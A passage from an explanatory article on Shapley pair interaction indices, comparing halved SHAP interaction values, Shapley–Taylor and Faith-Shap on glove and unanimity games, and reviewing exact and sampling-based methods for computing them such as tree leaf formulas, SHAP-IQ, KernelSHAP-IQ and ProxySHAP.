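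The pair index and the chaining index both extend the Shapley value for single players, so choosing that value does not determine how to measure interaction. The choice between the two indices depends on whether a partnership should count as one player or as several.

The same class of indices includes two extreme cases. If outsiders must not affect the index, all the weight falls on the empty coalition, and the index is the pair's dividend. If the index must measure the pair's interaction when every outsider is present, all the weight falls on the coalition of all outsiders. For players 1 and 2 of the glove game, the two extremes are 0 and −1, and the pair index is −1/2.

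### Why the pair index is not a payoff

The pair index uses the Shapley value's axioms, but it does not divide v(N) among the pairs. Efficiency applies only to the single-player values, which add up to v(N). In the glove game, the single-player values add up to the whole dollar, and the three pair indices add up to another 1/2.

Gevaert and Saeys explain that it would make no sense to pay two players individually and then again as a pair. They regard the pair index as additional information about which players work well together. Tsai and colleagues prefer indices that divide v(N) among single players and pairs, but this requires different axioms.

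The sum of the pair indices has no fixed relation to v(N). Player i's pair indices add up to v(N) − v(N without i) − v(i), so the sum over all pairs is half the total of these differences over all players. In an additive game, this sum is 0. If a coalition is worth 1 when it contains all n players and 0 otherwise, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has an index of 1/(n − 1), and the sum is n/2. With ten players, the sum is 5, while v(N) is 1.

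The pair index can also be negative in a monotone game, where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. In the glove game, for example, it is negative for players 1 and 2. Monotonicity keeps marginal contributions, and therefore Shapley values, at 0 or above, but the sign of the pair index depends on how one player's marginal contributions change when the other joins.

Two players can be important even if their index is 0. In an example from Kępczyński and Skibski, players A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no other pair cooperates. The pair index is 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C. But the two pairs are equally valuable when merged, since merging either pair into one player gives that player a Shapley value of 1.

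The merged player's value and the pair index satisfy different versions of the dummy axiom. When a dummy player joins a group, a measure of the group's worth should rise by that player's own worth, while a measure of interaction should become 0. Kępczyński and Skibski showed that the merged player's value and the pair index are counterparts under these two versions. Both give the dividend of a group of t players that contains i and j the coefficient 1/(t − 1), but the merged player's value also includes dividends of groups that contain only one of the two.

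## Dividing the total among single players and pairs

People who explain a total often want to divide all of it into an amount for each player's own part and an amount for each pair. Shapley values and pair indices together don't do this, because the Shapley values alone already add up to the total. In the glove game, the two sets sum to $1.50 instead of one dollar. Machine-learning researchers proposed several ways to make the amounts add up to the total.

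### What efficiency requires

Efficiency for single players and pairs requires that all the single terms and all the pair terms together add up to v(N). With the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms, it is enough to consider unanimity games. In the unanimity game on a group of t players, outsiders get nothing, alone or in pairs. Every member has the same single term a, and each of the t(t − 1)/2 pairs of members has the same pair term b. Efficiency then says

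t × a + [t(t − 1)/2] × b = 1.

For a group of one, this makes a equal to 1. For every larger group, it gives one equation with two unknowns, so these four axioms no longer determine the answer, although they do single out the Shapley value when only single players receive a share. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal (2020) therefore added another axiom in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*.

Dividing the equation by t gives

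a + (t − 1) × b/2 = 1/t.

The left side is a member's single term plus half of that member's pair terms, and the right side is the member's Shapley value. The same holds in every game by linearity, so any division that satisfies the four axioms gives each player the Shapley value if every pair splits its term equally. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) proved this for the indices discussed below in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. The only remaining choice is how much of a player's Shapley value to assign to the player alone and how much to the player's pairs.

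One way to divide the total is to use Hausken and Mohr's measure of one player's value to another. Baniecki and colleagues showed that this measure results from applying the Shapley value twice, the second time treating the first result as a game. In a unanimity game on t players, it gives each player a = 1/t² and each pair b = 2/t². Two players who achieve 1 together and nothing alone therefore have single terms of 1/4 each, which Baniecki and colleagues regard as a leak of joint effects into individual ones.

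### Half of each pair index

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, kept the pair index as the pair term and adjusted the single terms to fit. Their players are the input features of a predictive model, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and a coalition's worth is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Each of two players receives half of their pair index. What is left of a player's Shapley value is the main effect:

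main effect of i = φ_i − 1/2 × the sum of i's pair indices.

The results, which Lundberg and colleagues call SHAP interaction values, form a square table with the main effects on the diagonal. For the glove game it looks like this:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1/6 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Player 2 | −1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Player 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

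Each row of the table adds up to one player's Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to the dollar. All three main effects are 1/6, even though no player in this game earns anything alone.

The reason is that a player's pair indices add up to the player's contribution when arriving last minus the contribution when arriving first. If a player's average contribution changed in a straight line as the coalition grew, the Shapley value would lie exactly halfway between the first and last contributions, and subtracting half of their difference from it would leave v(i). The glove owners' contributions don't follow a straight line. Player 1 adds 0 when arriving first, 1/2 on average when second and 0 when last, so the average is 1/6 and the halfway point is 0. Player 3 adds 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 2/3 and the halfway point is 1/2. Each player's average is 1/6 above the halfway point, and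 the main effect includes that surplus.

Dividends give the same answer. With b = 1/(t − 1), the equation for unanimity games gives a = 1/t − 1/2, which is 0 for a pair and −1/6 for a group of three. The dividend of all three glove owners is −1, so each main effect is 0 + (−1)(−1/6) = 1/6. A single glove is also worth 1/6 in the altered glove game from the earlier section on dividends, which is the only game with the same values and pair indices in which the group of three has no dividend. A main effect is therefore a player's own worth in a simplified game, and it can differ from v(i) when three or more players interact.

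Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the construction to larger groups and named the results n-Shapley values, where n is the largest group size that receives a term. Lundberg and colleagues' version is the case n = 2. The case n = 3 adds the next term of the formula with Bernoulli numbers from the same earlier section. In the glove game, the main effects then drop to 0 and all the terms equal the dividends, as they always do once n equals the number of players. The main effect of 1/6 therefore results from stopping at pairs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) presents n-Shapley values as a richer explanation than Shapley values alone.

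### The Shapley–Taylor index

Sundararajan and colleagues made the opposite choice. Their interaction distribution axiom concerns games in which a coalition is worth a constant c if it contains all of a group T and 0 otherwise. In these games, the axiom gives nothing to a smaller group inside T unless that group has the largest size the explanation allows. If the explanation stops at pairs, single players get nothing in the unanimity game on any group of two or more. So a = 0, and the pairs share the whole amount equally, with b = 2/(t(t − 1)).

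The single term of player i is then simply v(i). The pair term is the Shapley–Taylor index:

sum over groups T containing both i and j of m(T) × 2/(t(t − 1)).

In the glove game, the single-player terms are 0. The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} each get 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the pair {1, 2} gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The terms sum to 1.

The index is also an average of second differences. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, it is the average second difference of i and j at the coalition already present when the earlier of the two arrives. In a three-player game, the third player is absent at that point with probability 2/3. The index is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 for players 1 and 3, and 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3 for players 1 and 2.

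The chaining interaction index uses the later arrival instead. It is twice the removal effect, while the Shapley–Taylor index is twice the gain from certain presence. The pair index is the sum of the removal effect and that gain, so it is the average of the other two indices. For players 1 and 3, the chaining index is 1/3, the Shapley–Taylor index is 2/3 and the pair index is 1/2.

The second half of the name comes from the Taylor series, which expresses a function through its derivatives at one point. Let g(p) be the expected worth when every player joins with probability p. Then

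g(1) = g′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − p) g″(p) dp.

The total v(N) is the sum of the single worths, g′(0), plus the integral of (1 − p)g″(p) from 0 to 1. That integral is a sum over pairs, in which each pair contributes its Shapley–Taylor index, the integral of 2(1 − p)D_ij(p). In the glove game, g(p) = 2p² − p³, so g′(0) is 0 and the integral of (1 − p)(4 − 6p) is 1. All of the dollar therefore comes from the pairs.

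Baniecki and colleagues derive the Shapley–Taylor index without the interaction distribution axiom. They define a game among the players other than i, in which a coalition S is worth the Shapley value that i would have if only i and the members of S took part. If i is player 1 of the glove game, this is 0 with nobody else, 0 with player 2, 1/2 with player 3 and 1/6 with both. In this new game, player 3's Shapley value is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3, and player 2's is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (1/6 − 1/2) = −1/6. Each is half of the Shapley–Taylor index for that player and player 1. Half of the index for i and j can therefore be read as the part of i's Shapley value that is due to j's participation.

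### The best approximation

The authors of the third division, Faith-Shap, started from a property of the Shapley value that its four axioms don't mention. Suppose that we predict the worth of every coalition by adding up one number per member, and that the prediction must be exact for the empty coalition and the grand coalition. If we weight the squared errors for the other coalitions suitably, the numbers that make the total error smallest are the Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues kept the weights and added a number for each pair, so that the predicted worth of S is the sum of the single terms of its members and the pair terms of all the pairs inside it. The weight of a coalition of s players is

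(n − 1) / [s(n − s) × the number of coalitions of size s].

With three players, all six coalitions of one or two players have the same weight, 1/3. The best approximation of the glove game has a term of 1/6 for each single player and pair terms of −1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. These match the values in Lundberg and colleagues' table once the two halves of each pair index are added together. The next table compares the predictions with the true worths.

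| Coalition | Worth | Predicted by Faith-Shap and by halved indices | Predicted by Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one player | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Single and pair terms cannot reproduce this game exactly, because its group of three has a nonzero dividend. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 on each of six coalitions, so its squared errors add up to 1/6. Shapley–Taylor is exact for single players but off by 1/3 on every pair, so its squared errors add up to 1/3, twice as much.

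Faith-Shap is the only best-fit index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. The Shapley–Taylor index also satisfies these four axioms, but it is not a best fit. If every coalition has equal weight and the fit no longer has to be exact, the pair terms of the best fit are the Banzhaf interaction indices, but the terms may not add up to v(N).

### A game with four players

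The three divisions all differ in the unanimity game on four players, where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all four players and 0 otherwise. The game has six pairs and four single players.

| Division | Each pair | Each player | All pairs | All players | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved pair indices | 1/3 | −1/4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | −1/5 | 9/5 | −4/5 | 1 |

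Each player belongs to three pairs. Adding half of each pair's term to the player's single term gives 1/4 in every row, which is the player's Shapley value.

The single terms are negative, even though no player harms anyone in this game, because they offset pair terms that give small coalitions more worth than they have. Shapley–Taylor has no negative terms to offset its pair terms, so it predicts 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 for a coalition of three players, which contains three pairs and is worth nothing.

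| Players in the coalition | Worth | Halved pair indices | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1/10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With Faith-Shap's weights, the total squared error is about 0.138 for Faith-Shap, 0.146 for the halved indices and 0.271 for Shapley–Taylor. The halved indices come close to the best approximation here, although they were not designed as one.

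*InstaSHAP* (2025) tabulates how each division shares out a group's dividend, for groups of up to twenty players. Shapley–Taylor gives single players no share of the dividend of any group of two or more.

| Size of the group | Halved indices, pair | Halved indices, player | Shapley–Taylor, pair | Faith-Shap, pair | Faith-Shap, player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
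| 4 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| 5 | 1/4 | −3/10 | 1/10 | 1/5 | −1/5 |
| 10 | 1/9 | −2/5 | 1/45 | 3/55 | −8/55 |

If no group larger than a pair has a dividend, all three divisions give each player v(i) and each pair its dividend. Bordt and von Luxburg proved the corresponding result for explanations that go beyond pairs. The halved indices and Faith-Shap also agree when no group larger than three has a dividend, which covers every three-player game. As groups get larger, a single player's share of the group's dividend approaches −1/2 under the halved indices, so a joint effect that needs many players can outweigh the main effects. Under Faith-Shap, that share shrinks toward 0.

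### Does the pair index exaggerate?

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* makes two criticisms of the pair index, each with an example. In a three-player game, each player adds 1 and all three together earn a bonus c, so the grand coalition is worth 3 + c. One would expect a main effect of 1 for each player and c/3 for each pair, which is what the Shapley–Taylor index gives. The pair indices are instead c/2 each and add up to 3c/2, which is 1.5 times the bonus. In the unanimity game on all n players, the pair indices add up to n/2, which grows with the number of players, so no single correction factor would remove the excess.

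The inflated pair indices then distort the main effects. In the game with the bonus, the Shapley value is 1 + c/3 and half the sum of a player's pair indices is c/2, so the main effect is 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. The paper mistakenly gives 1 − c/3, which is negative when c is above 3. The objection still holds, because a player who adds at least 1 to every coalition can have a negative main effect. It applies equally to Faith-Shap, whose single terms in this game are also 1 − c/6.

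The other example is the majority game, where the pair indices are all 0 although no player can win alone. Shapley–Taylor assigns 0 to each single player and divides the total equally among the pairs, which Sundararajan and colleagues find more reasonable for a game that is "all about interaction". They also object to the indices of larger groups. The index of the group of all players is −2 with three players, 6 with five and −20 with seven, although the total to be explained is always 1.

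The pair indices exaggerate the interaction only if they are added up. In the game with the bonus, two players' second difference is 0 without the third player and c with that player, so the average is c/2. The same is true of the other two pairs. All three indices measure the same bonus, so their sum counts it more than once. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the inflation arises because the index "was not designed to satisfy efficiency". Gevaert and Saeys make the general point with a game worth 8, in which they value each player at the average worth of the coalitions that include the player. The values are 4.25, 5 and 6. They note that this is a valid definition of a value but a poor way to divide 8. Similarly, the pair index was defined to measure how two players affect each other, and it is a poor rule for dividing a total.

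The zero in the majority game is also an accurate average, because the positive and negative second differences cancel. In the three-player version, the Shapley–Taylor index gives the positive difference a weight of 2/3 and equals 1/3, while chaining gives −1/3. The Shapley–Taylor value is positive because the index gives more weight to small coalitions.

Shapley–Taylor also misses some differences between games. If the players are interchangeable, its terms depend only on the worth of one player and the worth of the whole group. In a committee of nine, each pair gets 1/36 whether a bill needs two votes, five or all nine. The Shapley interaction index separates only the last case from the others, giving each pair 1/8 instead of 0.

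### Does Shapley–Taylor favor the pairs?

Tsai and colleagues object that the interaction distribution axiom "inordinately favors the topmost interactions". When an explanation stops at pairs, the single terms reflect only what players do alone, and everything else goes into the pair terms. In their example, eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each worker adds 1, and each pair on the team subtracts p because the two may fail to cooperate, so a team of s people is worth s − p × s(s − 1)/2 if s is at least 2. Tsai and colleagues argue that each person should get about 1 and each pair about −p.

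| Division | Each person, p = 0.1 | Each pair, p = 0.1 | Each person, p = 0.2 | Each pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved pair indices | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |

When p is 0.2, the full team of eleven is worth 0, and so is one person alone. Shapley–Taylor therefore gives 0 to every person and every pair, although a team of five is worth 3. Faith-Shap comes close to the expected numbers, but it gives 0.95 to a person who can do nothing alone, the kind of result the interaction distribution axiom is meant to prevent.

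When p is 0.1, the pair index is 0, Shapley–Taylor is positive and Faith-Shap is negative. The signs differ because the indices weight the second differences differently. The second difference is 1.9 when two people start a team, because the task needs both of them. It is −1.1 when one other person is already there, since either newcomer would be enough to get the task going, and −0.1 at each of the eight larger sizes. The 1.9 is large enough that its weight determines the sign of the average. That weight is 2/11 in Shapley–Taylor, 1/10 in the pair index and 1/22 in Faith-Shap.

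None of these weights is a mistake. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, describe the right way to extend the Shapley value to groups as an open question. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that, for explanation methods in general, asking which of two conflicting answers is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. In the example with eleven people, that preference can depend on how the number will be used. The relevant number is 1.9 for someone about to start a team of two, and −0.1 for someone adding people to a team of six. Faith-Shap nearly reproduces the −0.1, while Shapley–Taylor gives a positive number.

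## Computing and estimating the index

The pair index and its alternatives all average second differences of coalition worths, so computing them starts with those worths. A game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, and as n grows, obtaining their worths soon takes most of the computing time.

### The full table

A pair has 2ⁿ⁻² second differences, one for each coalition of the other players, and each uses four worths. Between them they use every worth in the game exactly once, because a coalition S appears only in the second difference at S without i and j. Even a single pair therefore needs the whole table, but the same table then serves all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The direct procedure is:

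1. Find the worth of every coalition and store it in a table.
2. Compute the weights t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)! for the sizes t from 0 to n − 2.
3. For each pair i and j, go through the coalitions T that contain neither player. Look up the four worths, form the second difference, multiply it by the weight for size t and add the result to the pair's total.

| Players | Worths | Pairs | Second differences for all pairs | Time to find the worths at 1 millisecond each |
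|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 milliseconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 11,520 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | about 50 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 435 | about 117 billion | 12 days |

With 20 players, a computer can do the arithmetic easily, but computing the worths takes much longer if each one requires a run of a large predictive model. At 100 milliseconds per run, evaluating the roughly one million coalitions takes 29 hours. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, evaluated every coalition only in games of up to 25 players, which have up to about 34 million coalitions.

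Another way to compute the indices from the table is to find the dividends first. For each player in turn, take the entry of every coalition that contains the player and subtract the entry of the same coalition without the player. After the last player, the table holds the dividends. In the glove game, this takes four subtractions for each of the three players, and the nonzero dividends are 1 for {1, 3}, 1 for {2, 3} and −1 for all three players. The index of a pair is the sum, over every coalition that contains the pair, of the coalition's dividend divided by one less than its size.

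Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, used the same player-by-player subtraction to compute the Faith-Shap index. They found that existing exact code for that index built a table with a row and a column for every coalition. With 20 players, such a table has about a trillion entries and takes up 8.8 terabytes, although the worths fit into 8 megabytes. By handling one player at a time, they computed the index for 20 players in under ten seconds.

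Any method for computing the index takes exponential time on some games, unless a well-known conjecture in complexity theory is false. Kim and Lee recall that computing Shapley values is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The pair index is no easier to compute, because any Shapley value can be turned into a pair index by adding a player j to the game. Every coalition without j is worth 0, and every coalition with j is worth what its other members were worth before. Player i's Shapley value is then 0 when j is absent and unchanged when j is present, so I_ij equals i's Shapley value in the original game.

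### Few dividends

The table is unnecessary if only a few groups have nonzero dividends and we know which ones. Thies and colleagues built test games of this kind, one with 70 players and 30 random groups of at most five members. Its full table would have about 10²¹ entries, but a group of five contains only ten pairs, so at most 300 additions give every pair index exactly. Researchers use such games to test estimators because they know the exact answer even when there are many players.

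### Decision trees

A decision tree sends a case through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds a prediction. Many predictive models add up the predictions of hundreds of trees. Because the pair index is linear, we can compute it for each tree and add up the results.

In the games of Lundberg and colleagues, the players are features. When a tree splits on a feature outside the coalition, the results from both branches are averaged, weighted by the share of training cases that went down each branch. Computing Shapley values directly from this definition takes time proportional to TL2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features. Their algorithm reduces this to TLD², where D is the greatest depth of a tree. It processes all the coalitions together and records only the proportion of coalitions of each size that reach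 each branch, because the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size. For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, one run took 0.08 seconds.

Running the algorithm twice for each feature j, once with j fixed as present and once with j fixed as absent, and subtracting the results gives I_ij for every other feature i at once. Repeating this for all M features takes time proportional to TMLD². The model with 100 features needs 200 runs, or about 16 seconds at the same speed. Every index is computed twice, once from each partner, and the two results should agree, which is a useful check on the code.

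That was the state of the art in 2018. In 2023 Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci found a formula that needs only one visit to each leaf. Suppose first that the tree's questions are simply whether each player is present. The path to a leaf then requires some players to be present and others to be absent, and ignores the rest. Let c be the number at the leaf. If i or j is not on the path, the leaf adds nothing to I_ij. Otherwise it adds

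± c × a! b! / (a + b + 1)!,

where a is the number of other players who must be present and b the number of other players who must be absent. The sign is plus if the path has the same requirement for i and j, and minus if one must be present and the other absent.

The formula follows from counting orders of arrival. Players i and j can affect whether a coalition reaches the leaf only if all a required players are already in it and none of the b excluded players are. If i and j arrive together as a single unit, the a players must all come before the pair and the b players after it, which happens in a! b! of the (a + b + 1)! possible orders.

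The glove game can be written as a small decision tree with two leaves of value 1. The root checks whether player 3 is present. If not, the worth is 0. If so, the next node checks for player 1, and the worth is 1 if player 1 is present. Otherwise, the last node checks for player 2, and the worth is 1 if player 2 is present and 0 if not.

| Path to the leaf | Players 1 and 3 | Players 2 and 3 | Players 1 and 2 |
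|---|---|---|---|
| 3 present, 1 present | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 present, 1 absent, 2 present | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Pair index | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

For players 1 and 3 at the lower leaf, the sign is minus because player 3 must be present and player 1 absent. The only other player on the path, player 2, must be present, so a is 1, b is 0 and the fraction is 1/2.

The formula also works for trees that ask about ordinary features, such as age, if the worth of a coalition is the tree's output when each feature outside the coalition takes its value from a background case instead of the case being explained. For a coalition to reach a leaf, a feature on the path must be in the coalition if only the explained case gives the required answer, and outside it if only the background case does. If both do, the feature doesn't matter, and if neither does, no coalition reaches the leaf. Thies and colleagues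 average the results over 50 background cases. These worths differ from those of Lundberg and colleagues, so the two methods can give different indices for the same model.

Thies and colleagues extended the leaf formula to any index that is a weighted sum of dividends, including the Banzhaf, chaining, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices. A leaf at depth D has at most D(D − 1)/2 pairs on its path, and a pair that never appears on the same path has an index of 0. The main alternative, used by ProxySPEX (2025), first converts the tree into Fourier coefficients, and a tree of depth D can have up to 4ᴰ of them. On nine datasets, the leaf formula was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than this method, except for some groups of three players in trees of depth 3.

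### Molecules and other networks

In a graph such as a molecule, the players can be the atoms, and a coalition's worth can be a model's prediction when average values replace the features of the atoms outside the coalition. If atoms interact mainly through their neighbors, a compact formula may reproduce the worths well. *TN-SHAP-G*, published in June 2026, fits such a formula, called a tensor network, to a sample of coalitions. Each atom has a small table of numbers, and atoms joined by an edge share an index that links their tables. Multiplying the tables and summing over the shared indices gives a predicted worth for any coalition. The range of the shared indices limits how strongly the parts of the molecule can depend on one another.

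The formula can also take probabilities as inputs, so it is a multilinear extension, and the diagonal integral gives its pair indices exactly. Replacing the entries 1 − p and p with −1 and 1 for both i and j gives their second derivative at each of the n − 1 values of p. None of these steps requires running the original model again.

Apart from rounding, the only source of error is the fit. If no predicted worth is wrong by more than ε, no pair index is wrong by more than 4ε, because the index is a weighted average of second differences, each containing four worths. The experiments measured accuracy by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. On two sets of small molecules, the similarity to the exact pair indices was 0.96 and 0.97, and for Shapley values it was above 0.99. The method reached a similarity of 0.95 with 10 to 100 times fewer model runs than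 random orders or SHAP-IQ, two sampling methods described below.

The speed of TN-SHAP-G is harder to judge. The paper compares it with GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph neural networks, on 20 molecules of up to 20 atoms. For a single request, TN-SHAP-G took 198 seconds and GraphSHAP-IQ took 12. TN-SHAP-G was clearly faster only at 50 or more requests about the same molecule, because it fits its formula once while the exact method starts again each time, though a user could avoid this by storing the exact results. With a smaller sample and a graphics processor, the average fitting time fell to about 4 seconds, and the break-even point to about five requests. The case for TN-SHAP-G is stronger when the model's inner workings are unknown, because GraphSHAP-IQ doesn't apply there. Pair indices can still be inaccurate even when the formula fits the worths well, and interactions between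 distant atoms need larger tables.

### Random orders and reused coalitions

Without a known structure, we can estimate the index by evaluating only some of the coalitions. The oldest approach uses random orders of arrival. We draw an order of all n players and, for each two neighbors in it, compute their second difference at the coalition of players ahead of them. For each pair, the average over many orders in which the two are neighbors approaches their index, because neighbors in a random order are like a pair who arrive together.

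Estimating the index from neighbors in random orders is inefficient because each order gives data on only a few pairs. With 20 players, an order has 19 pairs of neighbors out of 190 pairs, and computing their second differences takes the worths of 39 coalitions. An average of one observation per pair therefore takes about 390 evaluations.

SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses each evaluation for every pair. Since each worth enters a pair's index exactly once, we can write the index as a single sum over all coalitions S. With w(t) for the weight t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)! and s for the size of S, the worth v(S) has the coefficient

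- w(s − 2) if S contains both i and j,
- −w(s − 1) if S contains one of them,
- w(s) if S contains neither.

In the glove game, three coalitions are worth 1, and all the weights are 1/2. For players 1 and 3, the coalition {1, 3} contributes 1/2, {2, 3} contributes −1/2 and the grand coalition contributes 1/2, so their index is 1/2. One can estimate such a sum by drawing coalitions at random, multiplying each worth by its coefficient, dividing by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averaging the results. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average.

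Fumagalli and colleagues evaluate all of the smallest and largest coalitions if the limit on evaluations allows, and sample only the sizes in between. Each sampled coalition raises the estimates for some pairs and lowers them for others, and these changes cancel over the pairs containing any one player. The estimated indices for player i's pairs therefore add up to exactly the right total, v(N) − v(N without i) − v(i), however few coalitions are sampled.

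SHAP-IQ's individual estimates can still be noisy, because they depend on the worths rather than the differences between them. In an additive game every second difference is 0, so random orders give the correct index of 0 at once, while SHAP-IQ's estimates are 0 only on average. In most tests, however, the benefit of reuse outweighed the noise, and with up to 16,384 evaluations SHAP-IQ estimated pair indices with smaller errors than random orders did. These tests used a language model and an image classifier, each with 14 players, and artificial games with 30. A 2024 refinement, SVARM-IQ, reduces the noise by grouping coalitions by size and by whether they contain both, one or neither of the two players, then averaging each group separately.

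### Weighted regression

Because the Shapley values are a best fit to the worths, one can estimate them by regression on a sample of coalitions. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, proved a similar result for the pair index in games with at least four players. The regression has two stages:

1. Fit one number per player to the sampled worths. These numbers are estimates of the Shapley values.
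2. Fit one number per pair to the errors that remain. The prediction for a coalition S changes by minus half of the number for every pair that S splits, that is, every pair with one member inside S and one outside.

In the glove game, the prediction for {1, 3} starts at 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6. The coalition splits the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3}, whose indices of −1/2 and 1/2 cancel, so the prediction stays at 5/6, the same as in the approximation by halved pair indices.

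In the second stage, a coalition of t players has a weight of 1 divided by the number of ways to choose t − 2 players from n − 4. Coalitions of 0, 1, n − 1 and n players have a very large weight instead. If the sample covers all coalitions, the fitted numbers converge to the exact pair indices as that weight grows without limit. A simpler variant fits the players and pairs in one step. It is often more accurate with a small sample, but it does not converge to the pair index.

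In 2024, KernelSHAP-IQ was the most accurate method on several benchmarks, including models with 8 and 12 features. However, its regression has many unknowns. A game with 100 players has 4,950 pairs, so the regression needs at least that many sampled coalitions, and usually many more, to give useful answers.

### A substitute model and a correction

ProxySHAP, the method that Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, combines the leaf formula with the reuse of samples. It has four steps:

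1. Draw a sample of coalitions, with every size equally likely, and find their worths.
2. Train a tree model to predict a coalition's worth from the list of players in it. The default is XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Compute the pair indices of the tree model exactly with the leaf formula.
4. If a correction is worthwhile, estimate the pair indices of the errors, v minus the model's predictions, with SHAP-IQ's coefficients, and add them.

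The last two steps rely on linearity, since the index of v equals the index of the model's predictions plus the index of the errors. The tree model's indices can differ from those of v however well we compute them, but the corrected result is exact once the sample contains every coalition.

The correction also adds noise, which is why it is optional. Thies and colleagues proved a bound on the variance of SHAP-IQ's estimates when coalitions are drawn independently and every size is equally likely. The bound is proportional to the square of the largest worth and inversely proportional to the sample size. As the number of players n increases, the bound grows like log n for the Shapley value of a single player, n for a pair, and n² for a group of three. From 10 players to 100, the bound for single players doubles and the bound for pairs grows tenfold.

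Rare coalitions explain much of the difference. With 20 players, the coalition of just i and j has a 1 in 3,990 chance of being drawn and a coefficient of 1/19 in I_ij, so the estimator multiplies its worth by 3,990/19 = 210 whenever it is drawn. For a Shapley value, the corresponding coalition is player i alone, and the estimator multiplies its worth by only 21.

In ProxySHAP the same bound would apply to the tree model's errors instead of the worths. If the largest error is a tenth of the largest worth, the bound on the variance is 100 times smaller. Strictly, the theorem does not cover the method as Thies and colleagues run it, because they use the same coalitions to train the model and to estimate the correction. Separate samples gave worse results in their tests.

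They recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players. In larger games, the number of sampled coalitions should be much larger than the number of players n for pairs, and much larger than n² for groups of three. The rule for pairs is loose, since in medium-sized games the correction helped only above 10,000 sampled coalitions, hundreds of times the number of players. With 35,000 coalitions, it improved the pair indices in games with up to 90 players, but for the Banzhaf interaction index of a pair, it stopped helping at about 35 players.

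### The 2026 benchmark

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, using models for tabular data, images, text and molecules, as well as artificial games. The number of players ranged from 12 to 1,776. For most datasets, they explained 30 cases and measured the squared error of the estimates relative to the size of the true indices. ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most comparisons, often by several orders of magnitude. It outperformed ProxySPEX, previously the best method for small samples, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best for large ones.

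These results leave little reason to use random orders, SHAP-IQ or SVARM-IQ alone to estimate pair indices, although the correction still uses SHAP-IQ's coefficients. KernelSHAP-IQ is still useful in some cases. With large samples, it was the most accurate method for pairs on three datasets with 33 to 36 players. In some games a simple regression on players and pairs was a better substitute model than the trees, but it becomes too slow as the number of players grows.

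Accuracy also depends on the settings of the tree model. The default is 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6, but for games with more than 1,000 players, 2,000 trees of depth 3 were much more accurate at every sample size. A model with these settings can give a nonzero index to only a small fraction of the pairs. With 1,776 players there are about 1.6 million pairs, while 2,000 trees with eight leaves each and three pairs on each path cover at most 48,000.

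The evidence is weakest for the largest games. For data tables with more than 25 features, Thies and colleagues could compute the true indices only for tree-based models, which a tree-based substitute may imitate unusually easily. They acknowledge this and report that the advantage also holds for other kinds of model. But the games in which they knew the true indices of those other models were small, except for molecules with 35 players and artificial games with 70 and 90. The accuracy of ProxySHAP on a neural network with a thousand inputs has not yet been measured.

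## Use in decisions with several criteria

When a decision has three or five criteria, the table of worths is short and the pair indices are quick to compute. The worths are harder to obtain, because someone has to judge each one or an analyst has to infer it from past choices.

### Criteria as players

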